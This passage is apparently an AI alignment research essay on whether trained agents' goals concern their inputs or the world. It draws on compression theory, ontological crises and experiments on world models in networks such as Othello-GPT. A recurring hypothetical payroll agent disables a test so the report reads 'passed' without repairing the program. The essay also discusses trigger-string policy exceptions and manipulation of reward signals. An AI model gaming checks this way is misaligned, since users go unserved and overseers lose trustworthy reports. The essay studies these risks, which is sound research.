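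The experiments and theorems are too imprecise to distinguish between these two readings. The results on seven-digit functions show a rough exponential trend for lists of 128 bits, not for programs of a billion bits. In Musat's formula, a description length of a billion bits corresponds to a norm of about 33 million units, and a change of 240 bits changes the norm by about 8 units. The theorem only guarantees that a ratio approaches 1, and even a 1% error in that ratio would be more than 300,000 units. Changing the programming language could also reverse a gap of 240 bits.

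Two agents that respond in the same way to every possible input have the same policy and therefore the same K(π), however long the descriptions of their goals are. A bias towards simple functions can distinguish two agents' goals only if the agents would respond differently to some input, though that input may never occur in training.

When the difference does show up in training, the data can favor the more complex goal strongly enough to overcome a bias toward the simpler one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as two-part compression, which minimizes the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data given the hypothesis. They predict that a learner will start with simple shortcuts and move to more complex features once these shorten the description of the data by more bits than they add to the hypothesis. On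 a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks relied on changed in the same order as those of an ideal compressor.

For the payroll agent, this means counting the tickets on which a patch passes the tests but a reviewer rejects it. Each is an exception to the hypothesis that only the report matters. If an exception takes 8 bits to record, 30 such tickets take up 240 bits, and after the thirtieth the longer goal gives the shorter total. If one ticket in a thousand is an exception, reaching that point takes about 30,000 tickets. Marty and colleagues studied features for classifying data, so applying their work to goals is an extrapolation. But it gives developers a way to offset the longer goal's extra 240 bits, by including more tickets on which the two goals lead to different patches.

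The same comparison applies to a goal about molecules. Suppose the goal of making molecules of a certain shape takes 200 bits to describe for a world model that already represents molecules and their locations. That is 100 bits shorter than the goal that the program works for its users. If the model represents only files, commands and people, however, the description must include enough physics and chemistry to connect molecules with the agent's inputs and outputs. If that takes a million bits, the goal is far longer than either of the other two goals. Knowing the word "molecule" is not enough to avoid this extra length, because a language model could predict sentences in chemistry textbooks without any estimate of the molecules around the computers that run it. How far trained networks model the world behind their text is an empirical question.

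Description length also leaves out the computation an agent needs to act on its goal. An agent that wants molecular shapes has to work out on every ticket that writing good patches serves its purpose, whereas an agent that wants working software can skip that step. One researcher who has written at length about deceptive alignment thinks this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage of having a simpler goal.

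### What it costs to connect physics with inputs

The figures above assume a world model that already connects the world with the agent's inputs. Translations between physical states and an agent's inputs and outputs are called bridge rules. They lengthen hypotheses in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, and they probably take more bits than the laws of physics.

An ideal learner would master bridge rules of about a thousand bits after about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes, which makes them look easy to learn. Practical methods can take much longer. In some standard problems of choosing between uncertain options, the best guarantee for a well-known method requires time that grows with the square of the number of unknown bits, so ten times as many bits can take a hundred times as long. The worst case is a game in which the learner must guess a password and gets no reward until all of it is right.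 Each additional binary digit then doubles the learning time. Training a network is rarely that hard, because a nearly correct prediction scores better than a bad one, and the difference indicates how to improve.

Complex bridge rules favour input goals over world-state goals only in systems that don't model the world. A system that predicts its inputs from the state of the world already contains the rules, so neither kind of goal requires adding them.

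World-state goals can also need a second bridge, between physics and the concepts in the goal. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives the example of a paperclip maximizer that makes its best predictions in terms of quantum fields. It needs a rule for deciding which states of the fields contain paperclips, and this rule has the same drawbacks as the first bridge rule. How long a rule each goal needs depends on the world model. If the model is built out of particles, a molecular squiggle may need only a short rule, while a working payroll program needs a very long one. If the model is built out of files, payments and users, the reverse is true. Ngo's squiggles are therefore simple to specify only if intelligent systems end up with models built out of things like particles.

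The theory avoids the second bridge by attaching value to computations instead of physical states. For instance, a diamond maximizer would value certain simulations of the physics that defines diamonds, wherever in the universe they are carried out. But this awkwardly restricts what such an agent can prefer, since carrying out more computations can never make things worse. The destruction of the universe is then always the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones.

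Describing things in terms of inputs makes some odd exceptions simple to specify. Throwing a towel over a camera turns every pixel black, which is very simple to specify as an input but complicated to specify as an arrangement of matter. A predictor that works with inputs could add, in a few extra bits, that different laws of nature apply once the pixels go black. Policies have the same weakness. A policy that follows π until a certain string arrives, and then does something else, can be described in only about K(π) bits plus the bits for the string and the new behaviour. That is still longer than the description of π alone, so a preference for short policies is no reason to expect such an exception. But the exception takes far fewer bits to describe than one that depends on a fact about the world, such as whether the company has really stopped reviewing patches.

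### Tasks that only outcomes can define

Defenders of world-state goals can reply that success at most useful tasks has no known definition in terms of tokens. In an online discussion of a similar argument, one participant accepted chess and theorem proving as exceptions, because a program can verify a checkmate or a formal proof without facts about the future. For curing a cancer, designers only know how to define success by what happens to the patient. A definition that doesn't mention future states may exist, but nobody has one, and the participant expected it to be complicated. The participant also thought that a useful system must handle obstacles it has never met, and that this matters more than any computation it could save by ignoring the effects of its outputs.

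However, the network doesn't have to contain the designers' definition. Training uses only records of what happened to patients, and a policy can match those records through many separate habits. Whether a goal would be shorter than the habits depends on how varied the task is. Suppose the payroll agent needs 10,000 bits for a habit that handles one kind of ticket. With the invented figures above, the world model, planner and goal together take as many bits as about 100,000 habits, so habits take far fewer bits when there are only a handful of kinds of ticket. But a network that predicts text well may already have the world model. The planner and the goal then add only 100,300 bits, which is less than the habits would take for eleven or more kinds of ticket.

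This is the best answer I can construct from the objection's own premises. I accept that training simplifies a map from inputs to outputs, and still conclude that the system's goal is about the world.

 Simplifying the policy can favour such a goal whenever the network already has a world model and faces varied tasks.

This reply to the objection is weaker for systems with narrow tasks. Another commenter on Ngo's essay asked why a system that only answers one class of questions would have goals about the world. An agent that wanted to answer such a question would need a procedure Q for finding the answer. The procedure alone takes K(Q) bits to specify, while the agent takes those bits plus more for a goal and a planner. If training rewards only the answers, the goal and planner bring no benefit.

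### Whether the two descriptions differ at all

The dispute would dissolve if there were no fact about which description is right. *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* proposes that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is really doing. Task X reduces to task Y if any machine that does Y can help someone do X with little additional effort. In the essay's computational version of this criterion, a task is a way of processing information, and effort means resources such as time and memory. In its physical version, a task is a change in the state of the world, and effort includes energy, hardware and money.

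The essay gives the example of a phone that finds the shortest route to the pub. The phone only displays pixels, but anyone who has the phone can find the route with hardly any more work. The essay argues that this is all we mean when we say a computer finds a route.

This criterion does remove part of the dispute over the payroll agent. Someone with a machine that writes correct patches can repair the program just by installing them, and someone with a machine that repairs programs can get a patch by comparing the files before and after. It is therefore pointless to insist that the agent is merely producing tokens rather than repairing software.

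Under this criterion, making the program work and making the report read "passed" are still different goals, because the reduction works in only one direction. With sound tests, a machine that makes the program work also gets the report to read "passed". But a machine that gets this report by disabling a test doesn't help someone who wants employees to receive the right pay.

Commenters on the essay objected that exact reductions are rare and that partial ones fail in unusual conditions. One gave the example of a game engine that uses shortcuts to imitate the look of light. Describing this as simulating light does little harm in ordinary scenes, but it leads to bad predictions about scenes full of odd reflective and translucent materials. The essay's author replied that every such description has limits. A desktop computer multiplies matrices at room temperature but not in the sun's corona,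 so a claim about what a machine does should include the conditions under which it holds.

For the payroll agent, those conditions might be tickets with thorough tests that it cannot change. Under those conditions, repairing the program and getting the report to read "passed" reduce to each other, so by the criterion it is meaningless to ask which one the agent is really doing. The two no longer reduce to each other once the agent can edit the tests.

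## Goals over a system's own concepts, and what happens when the concepts change

A goal over internal concepts scores what a system makes of its inputs, such as whether the payroll agent takes the bug to be fixed. Lang, in *All of Leon Lang's Comments + Replies*, which collects an AI safety researcher's contributions to an online forum, wrote a goal of this kind as two functions:

f: O → F and U: F → ℝ.

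The representation f turns an observation, or a sequence of observations, into a list of features, and U turns that list into a number. The goal is the composition U∘f, which applies f and then U. In the simplest case U is linear, so U(z) = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ, where zⱼ is the activity of feature j. More activity in feature j raises U if aⱼ is positive and lowers U if aⱼ is negative.

### Short over features, long over inputs

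Lang commented that Ngo was using "compressed" in two senses, and the two functions let us state the difference exactly. In one sense, a representation is compressed when f activates only a few features for any given input. Suppose the payroll agent has a million features and fifty are active at a time. A list of the active ones takes fewer than 800 bits, while the ticket and the files may take a million.

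None of this makes f itself short, because f has to contain all the machinery that picks out the right fifty features.

The lengths combine as

K(U∘f) ≤ K(f) + K(U|f),

plus a few bits for joining the parts. If U rewards a single feature out of a million, then K(U|f) is about 20 bits, because log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. Now take two features of the payroll agent. One is active when the test report contains the word "passed", and the other when the agent takes the program to be working for its users. A goal over either feature costs 20 bits once f is in place. As rules about text, the first is a search for six letters, while the second needs a large part of f.

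This is a problem for Ngo's ranking of goals. A network needs most of f for its predictions, whatever its goal is. A pressure that shortens U but leaves f alone would therefore do little to favor squiggles over human welfare, provided the network has a feature for each. It might even favor goals about familiar things, because an efficient code gives short labels to features that are often active. A feature active on one input in a thousand would take about 10 bits, and one active on one in a billion about 30. Nobody has shown that networks store goals in such a code. Ngo's count of complexity includes the features that a concept depends on, which makes a dog more complex than a patch of fur. But if a network already uses those features for prediction, giving it a goal about fur instead of dogs would not make the network any simpler.

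### Variables that exist only in a model

The engineer who sent the ticket wants employees to be paid for the hours they worked. The servers store timesheets, not the hours themselves, so the engineer infers the hours from the timesheets. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable, meaning one that is not observed directly but that a model includes to explain observations. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in 2020 that human values are functions of the latent variables in people's models.

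He imagined an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures from two possible worlds and asking which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is happening in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much rather live in the world without it. If the pictures show mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that they want genocides kept out of sight. The person cares about the killing itself, which neither the pictures nor their own beliefs at the time fully reveal.

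To act on this preference, an AI has to find out which of its own variables, if any, correspond to the one in the person's model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. An agent whose model contains only timesheet entries has no variable for hours worked. An agent with a far more detailed model may have several candidates, and has to decide, for example, whether answering an email on the train counts as work. Some variables in a person's model correspond to nothing at all, as when the person wants an ancestor's ghost to find peace.

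The pointers problem also shows that f and U don't specify what a system applies them to. A system could apply them to the inputs it expects to receive, in which case a forged timesheet scores as well as an honest one. It could instead use its model to predict the hours actually worked and score those. A plan that includes forging timesheets then scores badly, because a model good enough to predict the plan's results also predicts that the hours worked won't match the timesheets. Two systems can therefore have the same concept of correct pay, and value it equally, but score plans that involve forgery differently.

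### Preferences without complete worlds

If people value variables in their models, it is doubtful that they have any utility function over complete world states. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued in 2020 that rational agents don't need one. He rejected the assumption that an agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe and assigns a number to each. An agent is much smaller than the universe and can't represent even one such configuration. Its beliefs and preferences are about events, such as a sound patch arriving by Friday, which leave the positions of nearly all atoms unspecified.

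Demski preferred a decision theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, which starts from events. Each event has a probability P and a value V, and for any two events A and B that can't both happen,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose a sound patch has probability 0.6 and value 10, and a faulty patch has probability 0.2 and value −2. The event that some patch arrives then has value (6 − 0.4)/0.8 = 7. The agent can later divide "a sound patch" into finer cases, as long as their probability-weighted average value is still 10. It never has to reach a finest level, so it doesn't need complete worlds.

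One of his examples bears on measuring the length of goals. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button at least once in an endless future. Its utility function assigns 1 to a world history if a press ever occurs and 0 otherwise. A program that reads the history moment by moment can return 1 when it reaches a press, but it can never return 0, because a press might still come later. No program computes this function, so it has no shortest program, even though the goal can be stated in one line. An agent that values events avoids this problem, because "a press occurs at some time" is an event like any other.

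Mathematicians can construct a set of complete worlds from any such collection of events, so an observer can still describe the agent in terms of worlds. But Demski argues that the agent itself doesn't have to use worlds. This matters for squiggles because Ngo's formula adds up value over every small volume at every moment. If an agent's concepts don't divide the universe into small volumes, that sum may be a long and unnatural goal for it.

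### The same goal in fewer words

As an agent learns, its concepts will change, and a goal that refers to the old ones then has to change its form. The commenter who had raised the orthogonality thesis against Ngo thought Ngo misread what happens then. A crude AI might be able to choose any whole number from 1 to 10, with the goal of choosing 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once its concepts improve, it understands the goal as choosing an even number. This description is shorter, but the same five numbers still satisfy the goal.

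The saving grows with the range. A list for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 needs a thousand yes-or-no answers, while "even" stays the same length. The critic argued that this kind of simplification reflects the ontology and hardly anything about the goal. A smarter AI describes nearly everything more briefly, including its goal, without searching for the shortest possible goal. The squiggle goal is supposed to be simple in a different sense, as one of the shortest goals within a single ontology, and the critic saw no reason why better concepts should move an AI towards it. Some small part of an old goal might turn out to make no sense, but the critic expected goals to carry over much as theories do. New theories usually reproduce what the old ones got right, as general relativity reproduces Newton's mechanics for small masses and low speeds.

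The example leaves out what happens when the AI encounters the number 12. The original list doesn't cover 12, "even" includes it, and "even and no greater than ten" excludes it but takes a few more bits to state. Both rules match the old goal on every case the AI could previously represent. A preference for short descriptions can therefore determine how a goal extends to new cases without changing it on any old one, and a more capable system will encounter many new cases.

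### Goals that have no short translation

Ngo replied with an example of a goal that is harder to translate into a new ontology. Suppose someone believed that the earth was flat and wanted to reach its edge. To express that goal faithfully today, they would have to describe a hypothetical world in which the earth has an edge, known physics is wrong, the photographs from space are fake, and governments are running an enormous conspiracy. That description in effect contains a second ontology. Ngo thinks the same pressure that simplifies people's beliefs also discourages them from keeping such a complicated goal. They would be more likely to adopt a similar goal that is simple in the new ontology, such as going into space, reaching the poles, or pushing back the frontiers of human exploration.

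He thinks the same happens, less strongly, to concepts that survive but become messy. Someone who took air to be a basic substance might have had a goal about air. They then learn from chemistry that air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. Now they have to decide whether a mixture with slightly different proportions is still air, and whether the right mixture counts at a very different pressure or temperature. Deciding these cases arbitrarily makes the goal's description long, so they may switch to a goal about gas, until a newer ontology makes "gas" messy too.

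The air example suggests how a series of reasonable-looking steps could take a goal far from where it began. The example applies only to things that an agent wants for their own sake. Most people want air because they want to breathe, and they can use that purpose to decide doubtful cases. Nobody who wants air for breathing would accept pure nitrogen instead, even though it is also a gas, because they would suffocate.

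Ngo and the critic disagree about whether a goal that has been translated into a new ontology can be translated back. The critic accepted that a smarter agent might merge two old goals after discovering that they were the same at a deeper level, but expected merged goals to differ only slightly, so that translating the new goal back would give approximately the original. Ngo at first took the critic to be claiming that the translation could be reversed exactly. He doesn't expect even the approximate version to hold, because he thinks many quite different old goals turn into the same simple one, such as going into space, and nobody could work out from the new goal which of them the agent had started with.

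One way to state the difference is to suppose that the new goal g is the one with the lowest value of

D(G, g) + λK(g),

where D(G, g) measures how far g departs from the old goal, K(g) is its length in the new ontology, and λ is the weight given to length. This formula is a reconstruction, and neither of them used it. With λ near zero, the agent keeps whatever faithful translation exists, however long, as the critic expects. With a large λ it accepts a distorted goal for the sake of a short one, as Ngo expects. For even numbers the value of λ makes no difference, because the faithful translation is also short. For the edge of the earth it decides everything.

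Neither side has much evidence about λ. Ngo cited his own mind, which he said often tries hard to simplify his moral goals. The critic replied that Ngo was not undergoing anything like the change in ontology that a large gain in capability would bring. If goals simplified this strongly even without such a change, people's desires should change more over short periods than they do. The value of λ probably also depends on what carries out the translation. An agent that deliberately protects its goals would set λ low, but a training program that adjusts parameters does not try to preserve the old goal.

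### A procedure for translating a goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a full procedure for translating a goal from one ontology to another in very small models. It begins with an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and can no longer tell which states it prefers. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can make plans. A goal defined over inputs would avoid the crisis, since the possible sequences of inputs stay the same when the ontology changes. He rejects that solution because the people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and any reward signal is a proxy for those changes that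 the agent may learn to manipulate.

His procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the model takes in the agent's action x, moves to a new state, and produces an observation. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and a matrix A holds the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

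The utility function U is defined on the old states. To extend it to the new ones, the procedure searches for a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution, which gives U∘φ. This has the same form as Lang's U∘f, except that φ translates from one set of concepts to another, while f translates from inputs to concepts.

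de Blanc asks that φ depend only on the structure of the models and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if they nearly do, φ should nearly match them. He also introduces a map in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. The two maps should let each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The procedure therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make the following sum as small as possible:

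Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. The sum has no term for the length of the resulting goal, so this is the λ = 0 case.

He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search program that starts from random values and makes repeated small improvements found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched the two new ends with the old ones, matched the second and fourth new cells with the second and third old cells, and divided the middle new cell about equally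 between those two old cells. The translated goal gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other cell, as most people would expect.

The same matrices can be used to translate a different goal, such as standing in the second cell from the left. The translated goal gives 1 to the second new cell and about 0.5 to the middle one, so it is messier than the original. Translating it back gives 0.85 to the second old cell and 0.14 to the third, which recovers the original goal somewhat imprecisely, whereas the right-end goal is recovered almost perfectly. This is probably because the agent can see when it is at an end, while the inner cells all look alike and differ only in their distances from the ends. In this example, the critic's expectation holds very well for a goal that the agent's inputs can identify, and less well for one about a hidden part of the model.

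Ngo's flat-earth example is harder for the procedure to handle. Suppose the agent discovers that its corridor is a ring, so it can walk right forever and never see an end. The old model contains a state in which the agent is certain to see the right end, but the new model gives that observation zero probability in every state. The last term in the sum is then infinite for every φ⁻¹, so the procedure can't choose between translations. Allowing a small chance of faulty vision would make the sum finite, but the choice of translation might then depend on the size of that chance.

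de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It assumes that the old and new models have the same possible actions and observations, and time steps of the same size, and it doesn't cover continuous models. It also needs a goal that someone has written down for a model they understand. He imagined a programmer specifying a utility function for one readable ontology, with software translating it into all the others before anyone switches the agent on. In a trained network nobody has written U down, and researchers may not be able to read the concepts it would apply to.

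He mentions an alternative in which the agent has a single model from the start, with utilities for only some of its states, and has to generalize to the rest, which is the same problem as with the number 12. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, which might help anyone who wants an AI to keep human values when its own picture changes.

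### Goals about computations

Goals about abstract algorithms or mathematical structures would not need redefining if an agent's theory of physics changed. For example, whether a certain program ever halts doesn't depend on whether the world consists of atoms or quantum fields. A participant in the discussion of Ngo's essay suggested such goals, extending an idea from decision theory that an agent should think of itself as an abstract algorithm instead of as the particular machine that runs it.

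An agent with the proposed goals would care little about the physical form of anything, except as it affects how efficiently matter computes. The participant therefore expected it to turn matter into computing hardware rather than squiggles, and to use that hardware to study and influence abstract things. The agent would still need physics to work out which arrangements of matter carry out which computations, and those rules change with its ontology. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* includes an account of this connection between matter and computation. People need the same matter, so a universe full of computers might be no better for them than one full of squiggles, unless the computations include something they value.

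## Evidence that trained networks model the world

The invented figure of 300 bits for the payroll agent's goal is based on the assumption that the agent already had a world model. The number of bits it takes to specify a world-state goal in a trained network depends on what the network already models.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for several different things. Their evidence also supports claims of different strength. One claim is that researchers can decode a fact about the world from a network's internal activity, even if the network doesn't use it. Another is that the fact affects the output, so altering its representation inside the network changes what the network does. A third is that the network has one consistent model, so it makes the same predictions about a state however that state came about.

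### A world model recovered from behaviour alone

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.

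The agent receives a goal and the history so far, then outputs an action. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these into a sequence, whose length is the goal's depth, or offer a choice between sequences. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. It assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

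The procedure for recovering P uses only the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the payroll company has an unreliable test that passes 30% of the time, and someone wants to learn this number from an agent. They offer it a choice of two goals, which are to run the test 100 times and have it pass at most r times, or to do the same and have it pass more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal. If r is 10, a good agent chooses more than 10 passes, and if r is 60, it chooses at most 60. As r rises, an optimal agent switches goals at r = 30, the median number of passes, which gives an estimate of 30/100. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole table of probabilities.

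An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate P̂ has an error, with the bound

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals of depth 101, the error for P = 0.3 is at most about 0.09. At depth 10,001, it is at most about 0.009. So even an agent that often fails needs an accurate model to do this well on long goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to P. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.006, which is six times P, so an agent could be good at long tasks and still badly misestimate how often a rare failure happens.

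The bound is useless at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that agents that only aim at the next state need no such model. If one command fixes a bug with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, an agent that looks one step ahead picks the first. It would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so its choice doesn't narrow down either number. This result applies to agents that choose actions. A language model learning to predict text also looks one token ahead, but it outputs probabilities, so anyone can read its predictions about the text directly.

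Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that any of the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to manage.

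The procedure takes a policy, which is an input-output description, and returns a world model. Someone who describes an agent purely as a function from inputs to outputs therefore can't conclude that it has no world model. If the agent is competent enough, the function determines one. The same program works for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so the world model takes few extra bits to describe once the policy is given.

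An earlier result covers agents that face new environments instead of new goals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showed that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of what produces its data. Adapting to these changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. If hours and pay always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until the company changes how it calculates pay.

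### Agents that see only part of the world

In the 2025 theorem, the agent sees the whole world state, so a model of its input is also a model of the world. The payroll agent never sees a payslip, so the theorem doesn't settle whether it models the world or only its input.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. An agent that randomizes still has to learn its environment, although the model recoverable from the agent is less accurate.

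In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asked what an agent must remember if it observes only part of its environment and has to perform well only on average. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories both end with the report "passed", but in one the payroll agent repaired the program and in the other it disabled the test. A customer will complain next month with probability 0.2 after the repair and 0.8 after the disabled test. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the histories, it has to make the same bet in both, so it wins 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other. An agent that remembers the difference can win 80% of the time in both. Averaged over the two histories, the forgetful agent wins 50% of the time, which is 37.5% less than the best possible rate of 80%. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore remember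 whether it repaired the program or disabled the test.

By varying the odds, a researcher can also recover the probability that the agent's behaviour implies for each outcome. These are probabilities of future observations, though, and Nayebi notes that different hidden processes can produce the same observations. The theorem also requires an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. Suppose no complaint or other consequence of a disabled test ever reaches the payroll agent, and no task depends on one. The agent can then do perfectly well without distinguishing the two histories. But it would need to distinguish them to have the goal that the program works for its users instead of the goal that the report reads "passed".

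### Boards inside a network

The theorems don't show where a network stores its world model or in what form. To find out, researchers have looked inside networks, often small ones trained on games, where the true state is easy to calculate.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on 20 million lists of random legal moves in Othello. In this game, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The model received the names of squares but never a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another copy, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorized games can't explain the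 result.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probes misjudged whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, did little better on the trained network than on the untrained one. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got linear probes to 99.6% accuracy by training them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network represented discs in this way rather than as black or white.

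An accurate probe shows that the network's internal activity contains information about the board, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the alteration, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the same altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors with the alteration and 2.59 without it. The network could not have memorized the right moves for impossible boards, so this is good evidence that it uses the represented board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by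 adding a single vector to the activity at each layer.

The network also showed signs of a second mechanism. From about the middle of the game, it often arrived at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board state. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board representation and a shortcut.

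Later work repeated the Othello experiments on other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that such models learn the board. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes can decode the board even from a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. The success of a probe may therefore be little evidence of how much the network uses the board.

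### Accurate predictions from an incoherent model

A network can also predict legal moves without representing the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states without keeping any record of the board.

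They therefore proposed tests that use longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, a network with a coherent model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, then applied these tests. The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and probes seemed able to decode the taxi's location. But the networks did badly on the new tests. The street maps that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' navigation also broke down when the researchers added detours. MIT's *Despite its impressive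 output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that one transformer did form a coherent model of Othello. It adds that networks trained on random choices formed more accurate models, perhaps because they had seen a wider range of possible moves.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Then they trained it further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each of five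 samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

Part of the failure may come from the data, because a planet's mass affects the force on it but hardly affects its orbit. That wouldn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

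This result counts against a step in Ngo's argument. He expects systems that predict well to find the short principles behind their data, but this network predicted almost perfectly and still didn't apply the short law to a closely related question. The network is small and has a narrow task, though, and this is only one case. A system that has to answer many kinds of questions about motion might do better.

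In the same study, Vafa and colleagues gave Othello networks a few games with arbitrarily labelled boards and observed how the networks labelled other games. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board. The transformer scored 0.703 on this, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.708. Four other designs improved with training on Othello moves, but none reached 0.7. The networks tended to give different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often produced one with some wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves.

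These results are compatible with the successful alterations of Othello-GPT. The network's representation of a square can drive its choice of moves even if training gives it no reason to use the full board for anything else. Nayebi's theorem predicts something similar, since a network trained to predict legal moves never has to distinguish boards for other purposes. But the tests by Vafa and colleagues measure what a network tends to learn from a little new data, so a network could fail them and still contain the information.

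### Language models and agents in 2026

Large language models learn from far more varied data than taxi routes or Othello games, so the failures of small networks may not carry over to them. Some of the best evidence comes from using a language model as a simulator. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts what will happen if an agent clicks or types something on a web page. A search program compares the predicted pages and picks an action. WebDreamer did better on a standard set of web tasks than agents that only reacted to the current page. The language model's predictions must therefore contain useful information about the effects of actions. But the system's designers supplied the search program, so the result doesn't show that a language model searches this way by itself.

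The survey leaves open whether the knowledge language models pick up from text is enough for reliable planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) is more sceptical. It summarizes earlier studies and accepts that language models represent game states and geographical coordinates, but it describes the models as often reactive and cites failures to track a changing state over several steps. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an unsound model look sound, and tests networks with sequences chosen to expose their mistakes.

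Developers can also train the world model directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment for agents, including terminals, web pages and software engineering. The paper cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as a reason to think that general agents need world models. For a coding agent, such a simulator predicts the text that the computer will return after a command, which is the agent's next input. These predictions are enough to plan for the word "passed", but planning for correct pay also requires predicting what the program will do at the company after the agent has finished.

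### What a goal about the world needs

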